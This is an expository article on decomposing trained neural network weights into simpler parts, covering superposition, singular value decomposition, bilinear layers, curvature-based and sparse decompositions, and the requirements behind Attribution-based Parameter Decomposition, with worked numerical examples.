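# Decomposing the Weights of Trained Neural Networks into Simpler Components

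## Weights, activations and features

Parameter decomposition is the attempt to write the weights of a trained neural network as a sum of simpler parts, each with a recognisable role in what the network does. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs are good. The result is a set of large tables of numbers without labels or visible divisions. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) compares the problem of understanding them to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions.

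Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, split the work of interpreting a network into three stages: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. A bad choice of parts undermines the two later stages. The units that engineers build networks from, such as neurons and layers, often seem to do several unrelated jobs at once, so many researchers look for parts that cut across them.

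### A matrix as a sum of simple parts

A network processes an input by computing a sequence of lists of numbers, called activations. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Most of the weights are in weight matrices, each of which turns one list (or vector) of activations into another. A matrix W with m rows and n columns takes a vector x of n numbers and returns a vector Wx of m numbers, which is the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by the matching entry of x. A network usually then adds a fixed vector, the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to each number. One of the simplest such functions, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without these steps between them, a series of matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

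The simplest non-zero matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product u vᵀ of two vectors, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. Applying it to an input x gives (u vᵀ)x = (v·x)u, where the dot product v·x measures how far x extends along v. The output is therefore always a multiple of u, and anything in the input perpendicular to v has no effect. The matrix is usually said to read along v, its read direction, and write along u, its write direction.

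If u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), their outer product has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The input (1, 1) has a dot product with v of 3 + 1 = 4, so the output is 4u = (4, 8). The input (1, −3) has a dot product with v of 3 − 3 = 0, so the output is zero. A second outer product, which reads along (0, 1) and writes along (1, 0), has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding it to the first gives a matrix W with the rows (3, 2) and (6, 2).

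The same W can also be split by column: one part reads along (1, 0) and writes along (3, 6), and the other reads along (0, 1) and writes along (2, 2). For the input (1, −3), W returns (−3, 0). In the original split, the part that reads along (0, 1) produces this output alone, while in the column split both parts contribute and partly cancel. For the input (0, 1), the column split needs only one part, but the original split needs both. Both splits reproduce W exactly, so any reason to prefer one has to come from the inputs the network actually receives and from what later layers do with the output.

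The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, and it never exceeds the number of rows or the number of columns. Singular value decomposition, the standard linear algebra method for splitting a matrix into outer products, uses exactly as many as the rank. A matrix can also be split into more outer products than its rank, and newer methods deliberately allow this.

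### The matrices of a transformer

Most language models now in use are transformers. A language model takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms that suit decomposition well. The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. The stream begins as the embedding of the token at that position, which the model looks up in an embedding matrix. Each layer multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get its input, then adds its output to the stream. The stream is therefore a running sum, and the layers pass information to one another only through it. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the sum into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function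 converts the scores into probabilities.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and turns the results into proportions that sum to one. The value and output matrices determine what information is moved. The head computes a value vector at each of those positions, averages the value vectors using these proportions, multiplies the average by the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

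Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. An input matrix maps the residual stream to a longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry of that vector separately, and an output matrix maps the result back. The entries of the longer vector are called neurons.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small model with four blocks, each containing one attention layer and one MLP layer. The residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and each block has six attention heads and 3,072 neurons. If the heads in a layer are counted together, each block has six weight matrices. The 24 matrices across the four blocks hold about 28 million weights, and the embedding brings the total to about 67 million.

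No single coordinate of the residual stream is special. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave the same but have different weights. The nonlinear function, however, acts on each neuron separately, which creates some pressure during training to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons.

### Features and superposition

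Researchers usually call such a meaningful quantity a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image or a mention of a particular famous person in a text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any of them. Defining it as any function of the input is too broad, because a mixture of cat and car would then count as much as cat. Counting only properties that people understand would exclude those nobody has noticed, such as chemical structures that a network may track when it predicts how proteins fold. They used the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular.

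A network often represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and when several features are present, their contributions to the vector add. These directions do not always coincide with single neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, which makes a network hard to interpret neuron by neuron.

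One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and a network can use these to store features. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with each other, so when one is present, the readings for others change slightly.

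To see whether training would produce this, Elhage, Hume and their co-authors built a very small network. In its simplest version, the input x consists of five numbers, each representing one feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the five numbers into two, h = Wx, and then reconstructs them approximately as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a bias. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by the importance that the experimenters assigned to each feature. Each column of W is the direction in the plane that represents one feature.

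When all five features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Sparsity matters because features that are present together can distort each other's readings. Let the five directions have length one and lie 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, then Wᵀh gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative bias can remove the small positive ones with some loss of accuracy. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, each gets a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, gets 0.62. Two or more of the five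 features are present on about 8 per cent of inputs at 90 per cent sparsity, and on about 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity. The pentagon arrangement is therefore useful only when features rarely occur together and the task tolerates the resulting errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, identifies rare features as the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

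The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. It does not measure how much superposition large language models contain, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of the results carry over to those models.

The toy model also shows why one might want to split a matrix into more parts than its rank. W has two rows and five columns, so its rank is at most two. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wrote it as five outer products, one for each column. Part c reads feature c from the input and writes that feature's direction in the plane. When only feature 3 is present, replacing W with its third part hardly changes the final output. Singular value decomposition yields at most two parts here, so it cannot separate the five, as they pointed out.

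### Decomposing activations or decomposing weights

The most popular tools for decomposing networks work on activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network trained separately on the activations of the network under study. Its encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer list of units, and its decoder adds up one fixed direction for each active unit. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original vector and penalises the use of many units at once, in the hope that each unit will represent one feature. A transcoder is built the same way but predicts the activations that leave a layer from those that enter it.

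These tools have found many units that people can interpret, including features that don't correspond cleanly to any single neuron. They also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when other researchers replaced the activations at one point in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

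Even if the copies were perfect, there would still be reason to study the weights, because a list of what a network represents does not identify which weights compute it. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a research post from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares relying on such a list to studying a program by watching its variables without ever reading the source code. Knowing that a model has a "Paris" feature does not explain how the model builds that feature from earlier ones or what it then does with it. A transcoder does map a layer's input to its output, but it uses its own weights and a different mathematical form, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues find it hard to trace its account back to the network parameters that perform the computation.

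Activations still matter when decomposing weights. In the small example above, we could choose between two exact splits of W only by looking at the inputs, and any method for finding which parts an input uses must run the network on data. In an earlier attempt to factor weights, Voss and colleagues reduced the weights of image-recognition neurons to a few factors and found that these explained much of the variation. However, some factors mixed opposite patterns, and the factors no longer lined up with the neurons on which the nonlinear function acts.

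### Removing a part and measuring the damage

To test whether a part of a network matters on a given input, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove it or scale it down, and compare the outputs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, multiply each rank-one part by a number m between 0 and 1. Setting m = 1 leaves the part intact, m = 0 removes it, and values in between ablate it partially. In the worked example, W turns (1, 1) into (5, 8). Removing the part that reads along (3, 1) leaves (1, 0), and halving it gives (3, 4). On the input (1, −3), the same ablations change nothing because the part's contribution is already zero. An ablation can also be harmless because of a later operation, such as a ReLU that would have removed the part's contribution anyway.

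A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so comparing the original model with the ablated one requires a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives the tokens probabilities pᵢ and the ablated model gives them qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 before the ablation and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.5 + 0.1 × log 0.25, or about 0.23 with natural logarithms.

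Cross-entropy loss instead compares the model's predictions with the actual text. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the first of the two tokens came next, the ablation raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.51. If the second did, the ablation lowers it from 2.30 to 0.92. An ablated model can therefore predict a passage better than the original does, even though its predictions no longer match the original's. This makes KL divergence the more direct test for studying a network's own computation. The 67-million-weight model above has a loss of 2.71 on text it did not train on, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in fifteen for the right token.

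### Three ways to proceed by steps

A decomposition method can remove one part at a time. Subtracting the outer product with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2) from the example matrix leaves a matrix with a single non-zero entry. This remainder is already rank-one, so the procedure stops. In a larger matrix, each removal limits what remains for the next, and the method needs a rule for choosing which part to remove first, such as the one with the largest effect.

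Another way is to divide coarse parts into finer ones. An investigator starts with the whole matrix as one part, which every input needs, and splits it when different inputs turn out to need different pieces. In the toy model, this splits W into its five columns. Knowing when to stop is harder in a network whose features nobody knows beforehand. Goodfire's researchers observe that larger sparse autoencoders yield more and finer features without converging on a true set.

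Merging combines many small parts into fewer large ones. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, into the toy model. No rank-one matrix can do that, so their method found two rank-one parts. Almost every input needs both, so it makes sense to treat them as one part. In those small models the groups were obvious. The researchers wrote an explicit merging procedure for the 2026 language model, but they seldom used it in their analyses because the small parts were usually interpretable without merging.

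## Splitting a matrix by the size or effect of its directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one parts by taking the largest, then the largest part of what remains, until nothing is left. It needs only the matrix, so it is fast and exact, but it does not account for how the network uses the matrix. Several newer methods also rank directions, but by some measure of their effect rather than by size.

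### Subtracting the strongest part

The strongest part of a matrix W comes from the unit-length input direction v that W stretches most. The length of the output Wv is the singular value σ, and Wv rescaled to length one is the write direction u. The strongest part is then σuvᵀ. Subtracting it leaves a matrix that maps v to zero. Deflation repeats this search and subtraction on each remainder. As Joneidi explains in *Decomposer Networks* (2025), each round converges to the next singular component, so enough rounds recover the whole SVD.

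Suppose a layer reads two features from an activation vector with two entries. It reads feature 1 along v₁ = (1, 0) and feature 2 along v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and writes each to its own output. W then has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the two read directions are about 53 degrees apart.

A simple way to find the direction that W stretches most is to start with almost any vector, multiply it by W and then by Wᵀ, and repeat. Starting from (1, 0), this gives (1.36, 0.48), then (2.08, 0.96), then about (3.29, 1.61). The ratio of the second entry to the first goes from 0.35 to 0.46 to 0.49 and approaches 0.5, so the read direction is (2, 1)/√5. W turns this vector into (2, 2)/√5, which has length 1.265. The strongest part of W has this length as its singular value, and its rows are (0.8, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.4). Subtracting it from W leaves the rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.4). This remainder is rank-one,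 with the read direction (1, −2)/√5 and the singular value 0.632, so the procedure ends after two rounds.

The SVD's two read directions are v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, each rescaled, so both mix the two features and neither matches a single one. The input (4, −3) is perpendicular to v₂, so only feature 1 responds, and W returns (4, 0). In the SVD, the first part contributes (2, 2) to that output and the second contributes (2, −2). The input (0, 5) is perpendicular to v₁, so only feature 2 responds, and W returns (0, 4). The first part again contributes (2, 2), and the second contributes (−2, 2). The first part, which is the larger, therefore gives the same response to two inputs that activate different features, and both parts are needed to produce the correct output for either input.

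This happens because SVD requires all read directions to be perpendicular to one another, and all write directions too. Since v₁ and v₂ are not perpendicular, SVD cannot return them both. If they were perpendicular and the layer wrote one more strongly than the other, SVD would recover both exactly. If it wrote them equally strongly, the singular values would tie, and any rotated pair of read directions would be equally valid. In practice, a little noise in the weights can mix the directions even when the singular values only nearly tie. SVD also fails whenever a layer handles more features than the matrix's rank, as in the five-feature toy model.

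Size can also mislead. The squared entries of W add up to 2, and the first part accounts for 1.6 of this. No other rank-one matrix comes closer to W, which is why engineers use SVD to compress matrices. Yet a network that kept only this part would give the same number on both outputs for every input, so its outputs would no longer distinguish the features. Size may mislead in large models too. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of trained transformers with those expected of random matrices. It reports clear departures from randomness among the smallest values as well as the largest, and the directions involved overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the activations.

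The decomposition also does not depend on which inputs the layer receives. If every input to W lay along (1, −2), the smaller part would produce the entire output. SVD does not take into account what happens to the output next, either. For the input (0, 5), the parts contribute (2, 2) and (−2, 2), which sum to (0, 4), and a ReLU leaves this sum unchanged. Applying the ReLU to each contribution separately gives (2, 2) and (0, 2), which sum to (2, 4). The ReLU therefore cannot be applied to the singular parts separately, although it can be applied separately to the contributions of the two features, (0, 0) and (0, 4).

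### Reading singular vectors as tokens

Singular directions can still be very easy to interpret. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture applied SVD to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-2 models. They decomposed the product of each attention head's value and output matrices and, separately, the input and output matrices of the MLP layers. They then multiplied each singular vector that lies in the residual stream by the unembedding matrix and looked at the tokens with the highest scores.

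Many of the lists had an obvious theme. One head near the end of GPT-2 medium's 24 blocks had directions for writing, recording, newspapers and social media. Another had a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. Lists from random matrices had no such themes. The first singular vector usually had no obvious theme either, since it tended to list only very common or very rare tokens.

Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions of the MLP input matrices by hand, counting a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth, and in the first few layers most directions had no clear theme. Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 label the top 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and it found a theme in about 70 to 80 per cent of them. These figures are rough, because GPT-3's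 answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt and it sometimes invented themes. In the hand labels, directions with smaller singular values were less often interpretable, but the automatic labels did not show this drop.

A readable list indicates what a direction could write, but not when the network uses it. Recognisable themes are also fairly easy to get from SVD, which produces them even from a simple table of how often each word occurs in each document. Removing a direction is a more telling test. When Millidge and Black subtracted the fire direction from its head, the probability of "fire" fell on a prompt that strongly called for the word, and fell more than when they removed other directions. Removing the ice direction raised the probability of "fire". These effects were specific, but removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because similar processing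 took place in many layers. The method also had little success with query and key matrices.

Later work has extended these readings. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds singular directions in attention heads that respond differently to masculine and feminine contexts and raise or lower the scores of fixed sets of tokens. *From Weights to Concepts* explains each singular vector of an attention head in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, as a small set of concepts. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes only the unembedding matrix, which takes a few lines of code and no input text. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* goes beyond listing tokens by pairing the read and write directions of GPT-2's MLP matrices into "detector–effector" units and measuring how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction.

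Others have kept the token readings but dropped size as the criterion. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) rotates a neuron's weight vector to find directions that give very high scores to a few tokens and scores near zero to the rest. It does this by maximising kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has heavy tails. The resulting directions matched the neurons' behaviour better than alternatives built on sparse autoencoders. But because the method selects for concentrated token scores, it favours computations that are visible in the vocabulary.

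### Eigenvectors of bilinear layers

Because SVD components cannot be traced through a ReLU, another approach is to build networks without ReLUs. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied MLP layers that use multiplication instead. A bilinear layer multiplies its input x by two matrices, L and R, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. If l and r are matching rows of L and R, the corresponding neuron has the value (l·x)(r·x). The output matrix adds up the neurons with fixed weights, so for any chosen output direction, the layer's output is xᵀQx, where Q is a single square matrix.

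Q can be made symmetric without changing this output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions it only rescales, and its eigenvalues are the scaling factors. With eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, the output along the chosen direction is λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + … This sum describes the layer exactly, including its nonlinearity, and no term depends on any other.

A neuron that computes the product x₁x₂ of its two inputs responds only when both are present. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, so the product can be written as ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If only one input is present, the two terms cancel. If both are present with the same sign, the positive term is larger. The eigenvectors describe the computation correctly, but they are again a sum and a difference of the two inputs.

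Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, using features that sparse autoencoders had found in the inputs and outputs of one layer. One output feature became active when a negation such as "not" occurred together with features that favour words like "bad", and it raised the probability of words like "good". Its matrix Q had two eigenvalues that stood out, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activated both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancelled, but adding a negation made the positive effect larger than the negative one. These two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers said they had cherry-picked this example, but across three language models, most output features had a correlation above 0.75 with a two-eigenvector approximation when the feature was active.

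The results were clearest in image classifiers, where the output directions are the digit or clothing classes. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the two leading positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected its lower part. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks were also similar, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the image edge, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design changes to images that made the network misclassify them, without having to run the network.

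The analysis must start from a meaningful output direction. In a deep language model, this usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, so the analysis again depends on data. The eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, and Pearce and colleagues expected this to make them harder to interpret when many have large eigenvalues.

The method does not apply to most existing models, because their MLP layers contain a nonlinear function that is not a product, so no single matrix Q describes the layer for every input. The drawbacks of switching to bilinear layers seem modest. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reached the same loss for equal training time and a slightly higher loss for equal data, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that fine-tuning can convert an existing language model. It also describes a problem with deep models, where tracing each eigenvector back to the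 eigenvectors of the previous layer multiplies their number at every layer.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this growth by decomposing the whole network at once. Their networks consist of bilinear layers between a linear embedding and a linear output, so the class scores are polynomials in the input. Their algorithm first goes from input to output, rewriting each layer so that it preserves lengths and passing the remaining factor to the next layer. It then works backwards from the output, calculating how much each direction between two layers contributes to the network's overall weights. Finally, it drops the directions that contribute least.

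They tested this on a three-layer network that recognises house numbers in street photographs with about 85 per cent accuracy, two percentage points below a comparable ReLU network. The algorithm removed about 70 per cent of the hidden dimensions without lowering accuracy. Applying SVD to each layer separately gave between 83 and 229 effective dimensions at the four points between layers, using a count that gives little weight to small singular values. The whole-network method gave between 2 and 13. A direction can be large in one layer's weights yet barely affect the output. But a ReLU anywhere in the network would break the polynomial form that the algorithm relies on, and the algorithm still measures importance from the weights alone, without using the images that the network receives.

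### Ranking directions by curvature

Methods that use data can analyse the weight directions of an ordinary network by their effect. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ranked weight directions by how sharply the loss curves when the weights move along them. In a trained model, a small change along a high-curvature direction increases the loss much more than an equally small change along a flat one.

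Large models have too many curvature values to calculate exactly, because the number of values grows with the square of the number of weights, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each MLP matrix, they averaged over about 20 million tokens to build two tables. A records how the incoming activations vary together, and G records how the gradients at the output vary together, where a gradient measures how the loss responds to small changes in the output. Each eigenvector vⱼ of A is a read direction with eigenvalue μⱼ, and each eigenvector uᵢ of G is a write direction with eigenvalue λᵢ. Each pair of a write direction and a read direction gives a rank-one matrix uᵢvⱼᵀ with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ. The original matrix is exactly the sum of all these rank-one matrices, each multiplied by the number uᵢᵀWvⱼ. This number measures size and is not used in the ranking.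 In the two-feature example, if most inputs lay along (1, −2), that read direction would rank first by its eigenvalue in A, although it ranks second in the SVD.

Merullo and colleagues used this ranking to separate memorised text from more general abilities. Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature, since a small change to the weights can stop a model from recalling a particular example. But different memorised examples depend on different directions, so each of these directions looks flat when averaged over many examples, while directions that many inputs share keep a high average curvature. They therefore expected memorised text to rely on the flat end of the ranking. In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, the flattest half of the read directions responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the top tenth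 responded 26 per cent more strongly to other text.

They then edited three of the model's layers, keeping enough of the highest-curvature pairs to account for 60 per cent of the total curvature and removing the rest. To test the edit, they gave the model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorised and checked whether it continued with the exact next 48. A second test used the endings of famous quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit. For comparison, they also edited the model with SVD and with Balanced Subnet, a method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove.

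| Edit | Exact recall, training text | Exact recall, quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. All three edits did some general damage. Both decompositions generalised to the quotations far better than Balanced Subnet did, but the difference between the two was small, so this test gives little reason to prefer curvature to size. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular directions of these matrices may happen to align with the main directions of the activations, but they did not test this directly. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations in the 1B version of the model, where exact recall fell to 27.7 per cent with curvature and 39.6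 per cent with SVD.

The curvature edit's advantage was also clearer in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10 per cent of its images. Both edits cut the recall of those false labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave the true label for 66.5 per cent of the mislabelled images, compared with 58.9 per cent after SVD. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 per cent to 71.7 per cent after the curvature edit and to 67.8 per cent after SVD.

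The edit affected some of the language model's abilities more than others. The edited model performed at 95 to 106 per cent of its original level on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 per cent on questions whose answers were in the prompt, 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions without such help, and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. In one word problem it wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78 per cent relative to the original on questions about the chief executives of companies.

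Arithmetic may depend on memorised sums, or on precise computations that few other inputs use. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which, because both would appear at the flat end of the ranking. They also tested only broad bands, such as the top tenth or the flattest half, so they could separate widely shared weights from narrowly used ones but could not identify what any single direction does. Within each matrix, the read directions are still perpendicular to one another, as are the write directions.

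### Sparse read and write directions

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, require the directions to be sparse instead of perpendicular. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Each part is still rank-one, but it reads from only some of the input coordinates and writes to only some of the output coordinates. They fix the number of parts and the total number of non-zero entries, then look for the factors that best reproduce the original matrix's outputs on a sample of activations. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so they improve one factor at a time while holding the other fixed.

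In the two-feature example, the SVD directions contain eight non-zero numbers. The original features contain only five, because feature 1 reads one coordinate and writes one, while feature 2 reads two and writes one. Sparsity therefore favours the original features over the SVD directions. But splitting W by columns also takes five numbers, so sparsity doesn't single out the original features. These counts also depend on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary in the residual stream.

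A variant of the method uses no data and minimises the difference from the original weights. On an MLP output matrix in GPT-2 Small with three quarters of the entries removed, this variant had a relative weight error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But the version fitted to activations predicted text better. A smaller weight error therefore did not mean that the model's behaviour was better preserved, and choosing SVD directions by size has the same weakness.

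Yan and colleagues then looked for the parts needed for four tasks, such as continuing a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned. They ranked the parts by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. To reach the same task performance, their method needed fewer non-zero connections than transcoders or a modified form of the 2026 parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues. They left the original form out of this comparison because it did not match the other methods' prediction loss. The advantage held in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B. Fitting the factors took less than 1 per cent of the data that the trained alternatives used.

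Exact SVD and an exact split along random perpendicular directions both needed more connections, so splitting the matrix into rank-one parts does not by itself explain the gain. But counting connections inherently favours sparse parts. A single SVD part of this GPT-2 matrix can have 3,840 connections, one for each of 3,072 neurons and 768 residual stream coordinates.

Errors build up when the method replaces many matrices. With all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small in sparse form, the loss was 3.90. Retraining the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the loss of an equally sparse model trained from scratch on 140 times as much text. But after this retraining, the parts no longer come only from the original weights and may partly reflect new learning. Yan and colleagues also found that parts feeding into a nonlinear function often interact there, and cautioned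 against assuming that every part is independent or has a single meaning.

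## What makes a part of the weights a mechanism

Any matrix can be part of a decomposition of W, because whatever remains after subtracting it from W can be another part. Choosing parts by size, curvature or sparsity narrows the options, but a large or sparse part may not be a mechanism, meaning a part of the computation that the network carries out. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed three requirements for a set of mechanisms and the first method that searches for parts meeting all three.

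### Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity

Parameter faithfulness requires the parts to add up to the original weights. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs, because networks with different weights can behave identically. Minimality requires that the network's output on any given input can be reproduced with as few parts as possible. Simplicity requires each part to use as little computational machinery as possible. Braun and colleagues measure this by summing the ranks of the part's matrices, so a single outer product in one layer scores 1, and a part with a rank-two matrix in each of three layers scores 6.

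Dropping any of the requirements allows useless decompositions. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as one part. That part equals the original weights, and every input needs only that part, but the network is no easier to understand. Without minimality, every weight could be its own part. These parts also add up to the original weights, and each is as simple as possible, since a matrix with one non-zero entry has rank one. But a typical input needs a large share of them, and each weight may contribute to many unrelated computations.

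Without faithfulness, a method could train a new small network for each kind of input. These networks could be simple and give the right outputs but compute them differently from the original. Braun and colleagues argue that a lack of faithfulness also explains why transcoders can split features endlessly. If a layer only applies a linear map, a larger transcoder can always approximate it with more, narrower units. Parts that must add up to the map can't be split endlessly in this way, so the best decomposition should be a single part containing the whole map.

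The three requirements together still leave a loophole. Someone could train a set of specialist networks unrelated to the original, then add one more part equal to the original weights minus all the specialists. The parts would add up exactly, and each input would need only its specialist. The extra part might be very complicated, but no input would need it. Braun and colleagues exclude such cases by also requiring that unneeded parts can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. This condition is known as mechanistic faithfulness. The specialists fail it because adding half of the extra part to one of them would generally ruin the output.

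### The shortest description

Minimality and simplicity pull in opposite directions, since larger parts mean that each input needs fewer of them. To weigh one against the other, Braun and colleagues use the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here the description lists the parts that influence the output on each input and how strongly they do so. If there are C parts in total, identifying one takes log₂ C bits. Recording its influence takes α bits for each unit of rank. The description length for an input x is therefore

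L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank),

where the sum covers only the parts that x uses. The log₂ C term penalises using many parts, and the α term penalises using complicated ones.

The table compares three exact splits of W, the two-by-five matrix in the toy model with five features. In this example, the input has one feature present, α is 8, and no feature's direction lies along an axis.

| Split of W | Parts in total | Parts used | Total rank used | Bits |
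|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16.0 |
| One part per weight | 10 | 2 | 2 | 22.6 |
| One part per feature | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10.3 |

The split by feature gives the shortest description here, but this depends on the inputs. If each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, the split by feature takes 5.2 bits per input on average and the whole matrix takes 6.6. If the same matrix received inputs in which each feature was absent only 70 per cent of the time, the split by feature would take 15.5 bits and the whole matrix 13.3, because several features would often be present together and listing them separately takes more bits than using the whole matrix.

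How finely the principle divides the network also depends on α, which someone has to choose. With α at zero, everything merges into the original network, and at very high values every part has rank one. Suppose the network uses two of 1,024 rank-one parts equally often. With α at 5, merging them shortens the description if more than half of the inputs that use one also use the other. With α at 20, the threshold is 80 per cent.

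The α term also has a weaker justification than the log₂ C term. When the AI safety organisation Apollo Research announced the method in a post, a reader asked why recording a part's influence should take more bits when its rank is higher, since the method computes only one number for the whole part. One of the researchers replied that they meant to record the influence of each rank-one piece separately, but agreed that this was unsatisfying, because nobody needs those separate numbers to know which parts to use. The reader suggested making simplicity a separate requirement. That would work, but the three requirements would no longer follow from a single principle.

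### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ in parameter space. Each part P_c is a vector of the same length, so it can combine weights from any neurons, attention heads or layers. Its entries can be larger than the original weights or have the opposite sign, provided the parts sum to θ. The parts start with random values, and training adjusts them while the original network stays fixed.

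Each training step starts by running the original network on a batch of inputs and estimating how much each part matters for each input. Testing every combination of ablations would take far too many runs, so APD uses gradients instead. For each of the network's d outputs, it computes how the output fₒ responds to small changes in the weights and takes the dot product of this gradient with the part. The part's attribution is

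A_c(x) = √[(1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · P_c)²].

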